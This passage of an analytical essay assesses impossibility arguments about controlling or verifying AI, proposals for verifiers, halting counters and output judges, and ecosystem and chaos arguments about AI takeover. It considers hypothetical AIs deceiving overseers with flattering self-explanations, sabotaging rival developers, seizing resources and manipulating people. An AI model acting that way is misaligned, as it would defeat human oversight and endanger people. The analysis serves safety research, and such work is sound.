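Yampolskiy would answer that imperfect control isn't enough, because he holds that there is no partial safety when human survival is at stake. Much of his paper depends on this premise, which isn't a theorem and seems too strong. We can't prove that no asteroid will destroy civilisation next year, but a one-in-a-billion chance of it is obviously better than one in ten. If the remaining risk from an AI can be made small enough, the lack of a perfect guarantee matters little, though the impossibility results don't show how small that risk can get.

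Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such results more carefully, using a table of 44 entries that records which have been proved. They list Rice's theorem and the uncontainability result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proved, but not the claim that people can't always switch an AI off, because it holds only under limited assumptions. The table lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the "Disobey!" argument for uncontrollability applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to people's control over themselves. The argument therefore doesn't identify anything special about AI.

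One of the survey's new results is close to Wolfram's concerns. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that the only perfectly correct explanation of an AI's decision is the entire computation that produced it. Any shorter explanation is a simplification, and several different simplifications will fit the same decision. A deceptive AI could give its overseers the one that makes it look benevolent. This is an argument against trusting an AI's account of itself, though the survey only sketches a proof.

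Newer papers make similar claims. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that the behaviour of any sufficiently expressive AI system will be undecidable and irreducible. But undecidability and irreducibility are separate properties, and proving one doesn't prove the other.

### Landry and Ellen on the limits of control systems

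Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has tried to restate Landry's reasoning for alignment researchers, argue from an AI's effects on the world instead of its program. They consider machinery that can do all the work needed to keep itself going. A present-day chip factory relies on its workers and on a worldwide human economy for parts, materials and energy, so it would soon have to close if it harmed too many people. Self-sufficient machinery would have no such check, so its safety would depend entirely on a control system that detects, models and corrects its harmful effects.

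Landry and Ellen think no control system could do this for long. It would have to be simpler than the machinery it controls, and the machinery's effects would spread through an even more complex environment. The control system therefore couldn't track which outputs would end up killing humans after a long chain of consequences. Landry and Ellen also expect a kind of natural selection among the machinery's parts. Parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them persist will become more common, and people might not be able to live in those surroundings.

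Researchers who tried to check the argument have complained that they couldn't. It draws on Landry's *An Immanent Metaphysics*, a 517-page book that uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in senses of its own. One critic looked through a shorter version and couldn't make sense of it. Ellen accepts that it would be too much to ask busy researchers to learn Landry's framework, and he and Landry have stopped calling the argument a proof and now call it "formal reasoning". Landry was working with the futurist Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of the argument. The same critic expected the model to yield a result like Rice's theorem, true but with premises too strong for it to matter much for AI.

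Anyone can assess one step in Landry and Ellen's argument, from "the control system can't model every effect" to "the control system will fail". It resembles the Good Regulator theorem, a 1970s result that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Brcic and Yampolskiy note, that theorem covers optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without any model of the weather because the room cools slowly enough for it to correct the error afterwards. Landry and Ellen's argument has more force for harms that build up unnoticed and can't be undone, but they would need to show that self-sufficient machinery must produce such harms and that nobody would notice in time.

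### What a developer can do about Rice's theorem

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects to the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, but engineers want to know about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy accepts that the containment proof applies only to the general case of arbitrary programs.

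The busy beaver, an example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, now illustrates how particular cases of an undecidable problem can be settled. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers. For machines with five states, the record stood at 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur mathematicians settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. The general problem remains undecidable, and even a particular case can take a lot of work. The five-state case was settled 35 years after the record-holder was discovered.

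CSER's objection isn't quite complete, because HaltHarm *is* one particular program, and only its input varies. Its behaviour is undecidable because it runs whatever program it receives, with no time limit, and does harm once that program finishes. So developers have to pick not just one particular program, but one that doesn't behave like this.

CSER also replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that it might still surpass people at every task they routinely face, because those tasks aren't arbitrary. That was easier to defend in 2021. Developers have since let AI agents write and run programs, as Wolfram did with ChatGPT. But even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have properties that are easy to prove. For example, an interpreter (a program that executes other programs) with no instruction for deleting files and no other way to reach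 the disk can still carry out any computation, but it will never delete a file. The ability to run any program makes some questions about a system undecidable, but its developers may not need to answer those questions.

Yampolskiy's own reply concerns people rather than computation. He agrees that in theory developers can design an AI with safety in mind, but he doubts that they will. He estimates that about 1% of researchers cared about safety, because about 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference and at most 100 went to its safety workshop. If those researchers are ten times as productive as the others, they do 1,000 out of 10,900 units of work, which gives them about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91% of cases, he says, we would face an arbitrary AI.

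Attendance at a workshop is a crude measure of who cares about safety, and the figures are from 2020. The use of "arbitrary" is also mistaken, because an AI that careless people build is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't make it unverifiable. Yampolskiy's claim is easier to defend if he means that such an AI would be hard to verify in practice. Training makes verification harder, because developers choose a neural network's structure and data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and nobody designs the resulting program to make a proof easier.

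#### Verifiers that may say "unknown"

Rice's theorem applies only to procedures that must always give a correct yes or no, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that may also answer "unknown". Suppose programs in some language can delete a file only by using an instruction called *delete*, and can't alter their own code. The verifier reads a program and answers "safe" if the instruction doesn't occur. If it does occur, the verifier tries a few time-limited runs, and answers "unsafe" if it sees one delete a file. Otherwise it answers "unknown", and the developers refuse to use the program. This verifier always finishes, and it never calls a dangerous program safe.

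Such a verifier would also refuse to certify HaltHarm, because the program's code contains a call to HarmHumans(). It could do this without determining whether T stops, and rejecting the program would lose nothing useful.

Alfonseca and colleagues don't say which way the errors in their "positive error rate" must go. A cautious verifier can make all its errors by refusing safe programs, and Rice's theorem guarantees only that it will always refuse some. How many of those would have been useful depends on the verifier and the property. The loss may be small for "never deletes a file", but for "never harms anyone" a cautious verifier might refuse every AI worth building. The theorem's defenders would then be right about the outcome, even though their argument from computability had failed.

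#### Time limits

Undecidability also depends on setting no limit on the number of steps, as in the question about rule 110. But real computers have finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same sequence of states forever.

A time limit also rules out Turing's construction, in which a program runs its own predictor and then does the opposite of what was predicted. If the program must stop after a million steps and the predictor needs two million, the program stops before the prediction is ready.

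By the same reasoning, no verifier that works for all million-step programs can take substantially less than a million steps, because a program would then have time to run the verifier and do the opposite of what it predicted. A time limit therefore makes the programs' behaviour decidable, but it leaves something very like irreducibility, since a fully general verifier can't work substantially faster than the programs run.

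### Building only from provable parts

In the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) turned these escape routes into a proposal. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should start from a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it, rather than try to align an arbitrary AI afterwards. Every system built this way has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

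The desired property is defined by a *judge*, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has written one. Any model that always stops can then easily be made aligned. The judge checks each output before the system releases it, and if the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a harmless dummy output that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore never releases a rejected output, and proving this doesn't require understanding the model.

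The requirement to stop is essential here because the judge can't check an output that never arrives. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, so its developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent is a language model in a loop that acts, looks at the result and acts again, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore give every agent a final state that it must reach in a reasonable number of steps and can't leave. The simplest way to do this is with a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps.

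The published version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also proposes giving the agent an incentive to stop. Its utility would be R(s) − αe^(βt), the reward for reaching a state s minus a penalty that grows exponentially with the time t. If the reward can never exceed 100, and α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 hours. The counter seems to me a much better idea, because the penalty works only if the agent really pursues the utility function that its developers gave it. Whether an AI does so is the problem that Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

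These safeguards make the model less capable. The judge has to run every time the model does, which slows it down, and each dummy output replaces an answer that might have been useful. According to the preprint, penalising an agent for running too long would also "reduce its capabilities in the time-domain". An agent that must stop after two days can't spend three months on a research project or monitor a power grid all year. Its operators could save its notes and restart it, but doing this repeatedly would recreate the endless loop with the operators as part of it, which may be a good thing if they read the notes before each restart.

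The judge is a bigger difficulty. It can easily reject an email that contains a password, but to reject every email that will cause harm, it must predict what the recipients will do, which brings back Wolfram's problem with broad definitions. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that several outputs cause together, as when an agent empties an account through a hundred small, unremarkable payments.

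Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their paper restates established theorems and contains no experiments. They also say that an AI that always halts isn't necessarily aligned, only that one could in principle decide whether it is. They suggest that the closest thing in use to what they describe is a system such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detects and blocks harmful outputs from a language model. Because the classifiers are themselves trained models, their developers can measure how often they fail but can't prove that they never will.

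### Decidable is not the same as feasible

Even without their claims about undecidability, defenders of the impossibility results have a good argument, because a decidable question may take far too long to answer. Melo and colleagues concede this. A network with an L-bit input has 2^L possible inputs, and checking them all against the judge is possible in principle but would take far too long.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 100,000 different tokens has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion prompts a second for a billion billion seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, would check 10^36 of them.

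A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as the proof about the leftmost cell of rule 30 does, so nobody has to check the prompts one at a time. For neural networks, however, such proofs are hard to find. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks exactly is *NP-complete*. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and every known method for solving these hardest problems takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

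The reason is that ReLUs can do logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is the logical "or", and 1 − a is "not a". So a network can test whether a set of logical conditions holds, and asking whether *any* input makes it answer "yes" means asking whether the conditions can all hold together. That is the original NP-complete problem. (A few extra units make sure that the inputs really are 0 or 1.)

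A small example shows where the exponential growth comes from. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. A quick verifier bounds each unit's output by 1, which bounds the sum only by 2, so it returns "unknown". An exact verifier checks two cases. If x is positive, only the first unit is on and the sum is x. If x is negative, only the second is on and the sum is −x. The result therefore never exceeds 1. In general, each unit may be on or off, so n units give up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

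NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers can often rule out most combinations early. Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. They could prove, for instance, that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Later tools can handle much larger networks, chiefly image classifiers, but they usually prove only that no small change to the pixels of one given picture will change the network's answer. Nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about all the prompts that a commercial language model might receive.

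Faster verifiers alone wouldn't close that gap. The aircraft networks have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write down exactly which situations are dangerous. Nobody can write a formula for the set of prompts to which a given answer would be dangerous, and without one there is nothing to verify. Yampolskiy quotes an analysis that makes the same point about actions: linking what an agent does to what happens in the world would require a complete model of the world. According to the analysis, a separate module that restricts the agent to a list of permitted actions is a little more promising, and would work for any kind of AI.

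Such a module is ordinary software, and so are the counter that stops an agent and the permission system that keeps the agent out of someone's email. Engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, including an operating system that CSER mentions. A proof about these parts holds no matter how unpredictable the network inside them is. But it covers only what the AI can do through them, not what people do after reading its answers.

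## The case that no single AI could dominate

Even if nobody can guarantee what an AI will do, people might still be safe if no AI could become powerful enough to take over. In his 2023 essay, Wolfram uses irreducibility to argue both that nobody can guarantee an AI's behaviour and that no single AI will end up on top of all the others.

### Wolfram's answer to the "apex intelligence"

In the part of his essay headed "So Will It End Badly?", Wolfram asks whether AIs might wipe us out. He grants that nature could too, but feels that the natural world, apart from accidents from space, is in a kind of equilibrium in which nothing too dramatic will happen. AIs are new, so they may not be in such an equilibrium. They might, for example, improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates everything else.

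Wolfram sees irreducibility "coming to the rescue" here, because he thinks it implies that no computational system can be best at everything. For any achievement, some other system will do better. He therefore expects an "ecosystem" in which many different AIs coexist and none dominates.

He bases this on metabiology, a field that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin started in order to study evolution with randomly mutating programs. In the simplest model, a single program computes a whole number and stops, and a larger number means a fitter program. Chaitin changes the program at random and keeps the change only if the new version computes a larger number. In the review magazine Inference, he describes metabiology as "programming without a programmer". Finding programs that compute larger numbers is a version of the busy beaver problem, so a fitter program always exists.

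Wolfram also gives a simpler example. For any limit on how many steps a Turing machine may run, some machine will exceed it and still eventually stop. If the limit is a million steps, a machine with a million and one states that moves one cell to the right in each state and then stops will exceed it.

That machine is completely predictable, so the example relies on there being no largest whole number rather than on irreducibility. It also needs machines of unlimited size. Among machines of a fixed size, such as the five-state busy beaver candidates, there is always a longest run. Real AIs run on a limited number of chips, so it matters less for them that a larger machine could always do better.

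Some achievements also have an upper limit. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, so a rival can at best draw. Wolfram's claim holds for open-ended tasks such as computing large numbers, but not for "whatever" achievement one specifies.

Chaitin's simplest model contains only one program at a time, rather than an ecosystem, and a better program eventually replaces each one. An AI that kept building better successors, each of which took over its predecessor's computers and money, would fit this model well. Wolfram's premise that something better always exists would hold, but one AI would still be in charge at any time.

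### Three AIs without an apex

Suppose we accept that every AI is worse than some other AI at something. It still doesn't follow that people are safe. Imagine three AIs, each of which is the best at one of three tasks, with these made-up scores:

| Task | AI A | AI B | AI C | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Hacking | 70 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Engineering | 70 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

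No AI here is an apex intelligence, because each one loses to another at two of the tasks. But the best human loses to every AI at every task. Wolfram's argument compares AIs with each other, while the danger to people depends on how AIs compare with people.

The example doesn't rule out a single winner among the AIs either. If hacking lets B shut down the computers that A and C run on, B can take over despite being worse at persuasion and engineering. Humans are in a similar position among animals. Cheetahs run faster than we do and dogs have a better sense of smell, but people largely decide whether cheetahs have anywhere left to live, because we are good enough at the things that give us control.

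A better argument for the ecosystem would start from pockets of reducibility, the useful shortcuts that exist within an irreducible world. If there are endlessly many of them, no AI can find them all, and different AIs will find different ones. Each could then sustain itself by doing something the others can't. Wolfram says something similar about jobs. In 1850 just over half of all American jobs were in agriculture, and the share has since fallen to a few per cent while other occupations have multiplied. He suggests that irreducibility keeps opening up new niches, which allows an economy to become this varied.

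This is a plausible reason to expect many specialised AIs, but specialists can flourish while somebody else holds the power. The American economy, for example, became more varied under a single federal government, which can tax and regulate every one of those occupations.

### Would anyone find the better AI in time?

Wolfram argues that a better system exists somewhere among all possible programs. To stop a dominant AI, somebody would have to find that system and run it in time. Chaitin's work gives some idea of how hard the search could be.

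*Mathematics of evolution* (2012), a blogger's note on the model, compares three ways of approaching the largest number that a program of limited size n can compute. The work grows exponentially with n for exhaustive search, about as n² for Chaitin's random mutations, and in proportion to n when a mathematician designs each improvement. Ignoring constant factors, for n = 100 that is roughly 10^30 steps for exhaustive search, 10,000 for random mutation and 100 for deliberate design.

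The high speed calculated for random mutation depends on an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether a program will stop. Chaitin assumes one because many mutated programs never stop and he has to discard them, but Turing proved that no program can do what the oracle does. Chaitin's *Life as Evolving Software* includes the heading "Hidden use of oracles". Without the oracle, the searcher must give up on each program after some time limit, and may discard the programs that would have run longest and computed the largest numbers.

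People can still make progress without an oracle if they search for something more modest. In *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, Wolfram changes the rule of a cellular automaton one step at a time, keeping each change that doesn't reduce fitness, such as the lifetime of the pattern. So the lack of an oracle isn't a reason to think better AIs are impossible to find. But the comparison between random mutation and design suggests that an AI that was already ahead, and good at designing AIs, might well find its own successor before anyone else found a rival. It could also buy up the chips a rival would need, or sabotage the rival's developers.

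Wolfram says that his ecosystem may be the final outcome but not what happens in the shorter term. He thinks the present tendency to centralise AI carries "a certain danger", because AI behaviour could become less stable than it would be among many AIs in equilibrium. His worry that AIs may inherit our drive to win also concerns this period, before the AIs reach an equilibrium on their own.

These concessions are large, because if an AI gained lasting control over humanity next decade, it wouldn't help that a better one was bound to exist eventually. An argument about the long run can't show that the years before then will be safe, and Wolfram doesn't claim that it does.

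### Zenil's group and the case for many misaligned AIs

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, and his co-authors want people to create such an ecosystem on purpose. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2025), they argue that full alignment is mathematically impossible, and that people should therefore cultivate AIs with different and only partly overlapping goals, so that no single system "dominates destructively". They call this variety "agentic neurodivergence". The preprint came out in May 2025, and a peer-reviewed version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026.

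The impossibility proof works like the one for HaltHarm. It uses an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose outputs settle down only if the machine stops. So no procedure can determine for every agent whether its outputs will settle down, but people may still be able to determine this for a particular agent.

The theorem says that nobody can decide in general whether an AI is aligned, but it doesn't show that every advanced AI will be misaligned. A particular AI might behave exactly as its users intend even if nobody could prove it. The theorem is still a reason to plan for misalignment, since people may be unable to rule it out.

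Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that variety is safer because, among n independent AIs with unrelated goals, the chance that all become harmful at once falls exponentially as n increases. If each of five AIs has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But, as with Wolfram's competing content providers, the chance that at least one becomes harmful is much higher, about 41% in this example. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if the harmless AIs can stop the harmful ones.

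The AIs also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them harmful, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. The chance that all five become harmful is then at least 2%, which is 2,000 times higher than if they were independent, and adding more AIs with the same flaw won't reduce it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that similarities between the models in their own experiment may come from shared biases in the training data.

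### What happened in the debates

For the experiment, the group had language models debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, whether nations should provide a universal basic income, and how to end the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The group held each debate twice, with different participants, and collected 1,029 comments in all.

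One set of debates used models that the group classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok-2, LLaMA and Mistral. A human expert in AI ethics joined these debates to provoke the models, for instance by questioning the value of human life. The other set used open models, which anyone can download and modify. Two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as "red agents" meant to unsettle the others. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures such as government by AI to protect ecosystems.

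*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, gives the rules for the debates. The participants took turns, and each remembered the last ten comments. The red agents intervened 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or earlier if the participants began to repeat themselves or converge.

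The researchers measured changes of opinion with an "opinion stability index". Similarity in meaning to the previous seven comments made up 40% of each comment's score, while stability in the text's complexity and stability in its emotional tone made up 30% each. When the score fell below a threshold for that topic, they counted a change of opinion. They attributed the change to a red agent if one had recently said something similar, or if the change followed shifts in a red agent's own comments.

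The proprietary models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, their tone became steadily more positive, and the human rarely changed the models' opinions. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters, and the red agents seemed to influence most of the other participants. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are more varied and easier to steer, and that this makes an ecosystem of AIs more resilient.

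The two sets of debates differed in too many ways to support that comparison. The open models faced two AI provocateurs, while the proprietary ones faced one human, who had instructions to avoid overtly harmful statements. According to the preprint, the second AI provocateur probably explains some of the difference. The results for the open debates also include roughly twice as many participants, which could by itself produce more clusters. The division between the groups is also unclear, since the preprint's list of open models includes a version of LLaMA.

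It is also doubtful that the index measures opinions. It compares a comment with the recent conversation, so it could record a change of opinion when a model kept the same view and the rest of the conversation changed. The complexity score is calculated by splitting the text's binary code into four-bit blocks. Only 16 such blocks are possible, and almost any comment of a few sentences will contain all of them, so the score will mostly reflect the comment's length.

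The test for a red agent's influence is easy to pass too. One of its two versions averages scores for closeness in time and similarity in meaning, and counts anything above 0.6 as influence. In a debate of 50 comments, the comment right after a red agent's gets about 0.8 for time, so it needs a similarity of only 0.4, which two comments on the same ethical question could easily reach. With two red agents in a debate, many changes will happen to come right after one of them.

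The researchers checked these measures themselves on a sample of the debates. They used ChatGPT to classify how risky each comment was, although ChatGPT was also one of the debaters.

Even perfect measures wouldn't have shown whether variety prevents domination. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, describes a simulated setting with resources, cooperative tasks and room for conflict, but its results cover only what the models wrote in the debates, not whether any model seized resources or others stopped it. Dolan (2026), in *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment*, nevertheless wrote on the news site PsyPost that the research provides evidence that a balanced ecosystem helps prevent destructive dominance. The journal paper has apparently drawn no scholarly reply.

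In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, Zenil says the group showed that agents can influence one another without central control. The debates do seem to support this narrower claim, but such influence isn't clearly beneficial. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-phi, often agreed with the red agents, whose comments were the most likely to favour harming humans. If people can persuade an AI to drop a harmful plan, another AI may also be able to persuade it to adopt one.

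Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) provide better evidence for this in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*. They gave AI agents a test designed to reveal how people make choices, and found that the agents were typically much more sensitive than people to how options were presented. Some nudges led the agents to better results and others to worse ones. The most advanced reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial extra cost. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues warn, however, that a stubborn AI would be hard to correct if it turned out to be misaligned.

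### Would an ecosystem of AIs protect people?

An ecosystem can be stable without being safe for every species in it. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, yet life has continued. Similarly, many AIs could compete for electricity and land until little was left for people, even if no single AI was in overall control. AIs could also cooperate, and a group that took control together would be as bad for people as a single AI that did.

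Defenders of the ecosystem answer that competition creates "checks and balances". Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues expect AIs that are misaligned but not hostile to neutralise hostile ones, and want people to team up with whichever AIs are closest to human interests. They add that variety could slow any convergence on harmful behaviour, giving people more time to respond. They think human misuse is the main danger, and doubt that AIs would want to take over, because AIs haven't evolved to survive and compete. Wolfram is less sure that AIs wouldn't want to take over, because he worries about an inherited drive to win.

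Checks and balances would help people only if some of the AIs had a reason to protect them. Suppose three AIs all want farmland for data centres. Each will try to stop the others from taking its share, but that gives none of them a reason to stop the others from taking people's share.

People could offer such a reason by being useful allies, but they can hold more than a fifth of the power and still have no influence. Suppose three AIs have 26% of the power each, people have 22%, and, as in a vote, any coalition with more than half gets its way. Any two AIs have 52% and can do as they like. People and one AI have only 48%, so no AI gains anything by taking people's side.

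If each AI instead has 24% and people have 28%, two AIs together have only 48%, while people and any one AI have 52%. Every AI then has a reason to bargain with people, and can get its way without them only if all three AIs unite. The defenders' answer therefore works here but not in the other case, although both have three equally strong AIs and no apex.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think their impossibility proof is also a reason to doubt that AIs would unite, because it applies to alignment between AIs as well. They say this ensures that people can steer AIs or find AI partners to counteract a harmful one. But the proof shows only that no general procedure can predict whether an agent's behaviour will settle down. It doesn't show that three particular AIs will fail to cooperate. Elsewhere in the preprint, the group also says that the same proof makes steering an AI impossible. Whether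 people keep enough power to be worth having as allies depends on how much control they hand over to AIs, for example of power stations and chip factories, and how quickly.

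## The case that chaos limits how far any AI can plan

An AI with no rivals would still need a plan for taking over, and some researchers think the world is too unpredictable for the most elaborate plans to work. Their main reason is that the world is chaotic, so small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Even an AI that could compute anything instantly would therefore be limited in how far ahead it could predict.

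### How far ahead one can predict a pinball

The fullest version of this argument comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches how advanced AI may develop. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger (2023) considers a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

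Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance e when it reaches a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a point where the surface is tilted differently, by an angle of at least e/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball's direction is then off by at least 2e/R. After crossing a gap of length L to the next disk, the ball is off by a distance of at least 2Le/R. Heninger uses a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

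The ball stays predictable until the error is about as large as the features of the table. If the starting error is d and the features have size s, that takes about log(s/d)/log 5 bounces. An error of 10^-10 m, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 10 cm in about 13 bounces. Heninger stops at 12 bounces, when the error has reached 2.4 cm and the ball may miss a disk it was heading straight for. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces (log 1,000/log 5).

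Heninger argues that nobody could measure the ball's position that precisely, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's speed uncertain if its position is known to within less than an atom's width. This overstates how much the principle affects such a heavy object. For a standard 80-gram pinball moving at walking pace, it starts to matter only at around 10^-17 m. But even that precision would allow someone to predict only about 23 bounces in total, so Heninger's conclusion that no intelligence could predict the hundredth bounce still holds.

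Expert players can still keep a real pinball in play for a long time. Heninger acknowledges that they do this by catching it on the flippers and aiming for the parts of the table where it moves predictably.

### Where a superintelligence would have little advantage

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at virtually everything. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the point with three games. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an AI can't do better. Chess can be played much better than the best human plays it, and computers overtook the best human in 1997. Planning a pinball's path many bounces ahead is so hard that a superintelligence would be bad at it too.

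The weather is a more practical example. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess from historical averages. A superintelligence might have better instruments and models, but each extra day of useful forecasts would require a large improvement in both.

The statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when individual events are not. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but past records show how often it rains there at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than we can. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so they can't be forecast either.

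A superintelligence could still have a large overall advantage despite these limits. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each with a robot body and thinking at 100 times human speed. It would be no more omniscient than we are, and its forecasts for next year's weather might be no better than ours, but it would have an enormous advantage in building things, writing software and doing research. A low ceiling on performance at some tasks matters for AI risk only if a takeover depends on those tasks.

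### Stories that depend on exact predictions

Some stories about AI takeover depend on the AI predicting a long chain of events. In one, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice. That changes the user's next conversation, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends with microscopic factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic. It also admits that it never found the story in writing, and that few people's worries about AI rest on it. A similar plan would be more realistic if the AI could keep talking to people, because each prediction would have to hold only until the next conversation.

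Chaos also weakens the idea that an AI could copy a person's brain into a computer, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the real person whichever one worked. If the copy soon stopped behaving like the person, its reactions would be a poor guide to the person's. The same problem affects a stranger threat people have discussed, in which an AI says it will torture many simulated copies of you unless you obey, and you can't be sure you aren't one of them. For the threat to work, the AI would need copies good enough to leave you in doubt.

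How well this works depends on whether brains are chaotic, and the evidence is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers flashed a light at retinas from salamander larvae and humans. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, its response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, the response became chaotic. Other researchers have found chaos in single neurons and small networks of neurons. Scalp electrode recordings of the whole brain don't settle whether its normal activity is chaotic or just noisy. The clearest evidence comes from epileptic seizures, during which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

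AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This seems too short if errors grow as they do in a seizure. At that rate, an initial error of one part in a billion would take 9 to 15 seconds to double the roughly 30 times needed to make the forecast useless. In some small networks, errors double in a few thousandths of a second, and at that rate the forecast would fail much sooner. Either way, an AI couldn't simulate someone's brain to predict their exact thoughts for the rest of the day.

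AI Impacts' review also describes a less comforting experiment, on the neurons that process smell in rabbits. These neurons normally fire chaotically, but when a rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise, they settle into a regular rhythm that differs for each smell. A chaotic system can therefore respond predictably to the right stimulus. Someone who wanted to influence a person might look for such stimuli instead of trying to simulate the whole brain.

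Manipulators also seldom need to predict any one person exactly. If 3% of people fall for a certain fake email, a criminal who sends it to 10,000 people can expect about 300 victims without knowing who they will be. AI Impacts grants that some human behaviour is predictable, and suggests checking how far persuasion can go by looking at how well the most capable human brainwashers do, though it hadn't done this when it published its review. Its evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could totally control a chosen individual, but a weak reason to doubt that it could carry out ordinary fraud or propaganda on a huge scale.

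### Dangers that chaos leaves in place

AI Impacts points out that people can often redesign a chaotic system to remove the chaos, or steer the system with small, frequent corrections. Traffic can be chaotic, for instance, so engineers design roads to keep it flowing smoothly. AI Impacts doesn't claim that chaos makes advanced AI safe.

AI Impacts also expects any intelligent planner to prefer a less chaotic world, because planning is easier there. It compares this to planned forests, farms and cities, which tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. Although AI Impacts doesn't pursue the point, this suggests that an AI that found people too unpredictable to manipulate reliably would have a reason to choose plans that depended on them as little as possible.

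In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Heninger puts the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that ends humanity at perhaps 3%, which he describes as a gut feeling. His reasons go well beyond chaos and include doubts about how capable AI will become. He guesses that the most important threats involve things like hacking nuclear arsenals or engineering viruses. Someone could attempt either without forecasting a long chain of human reactions.

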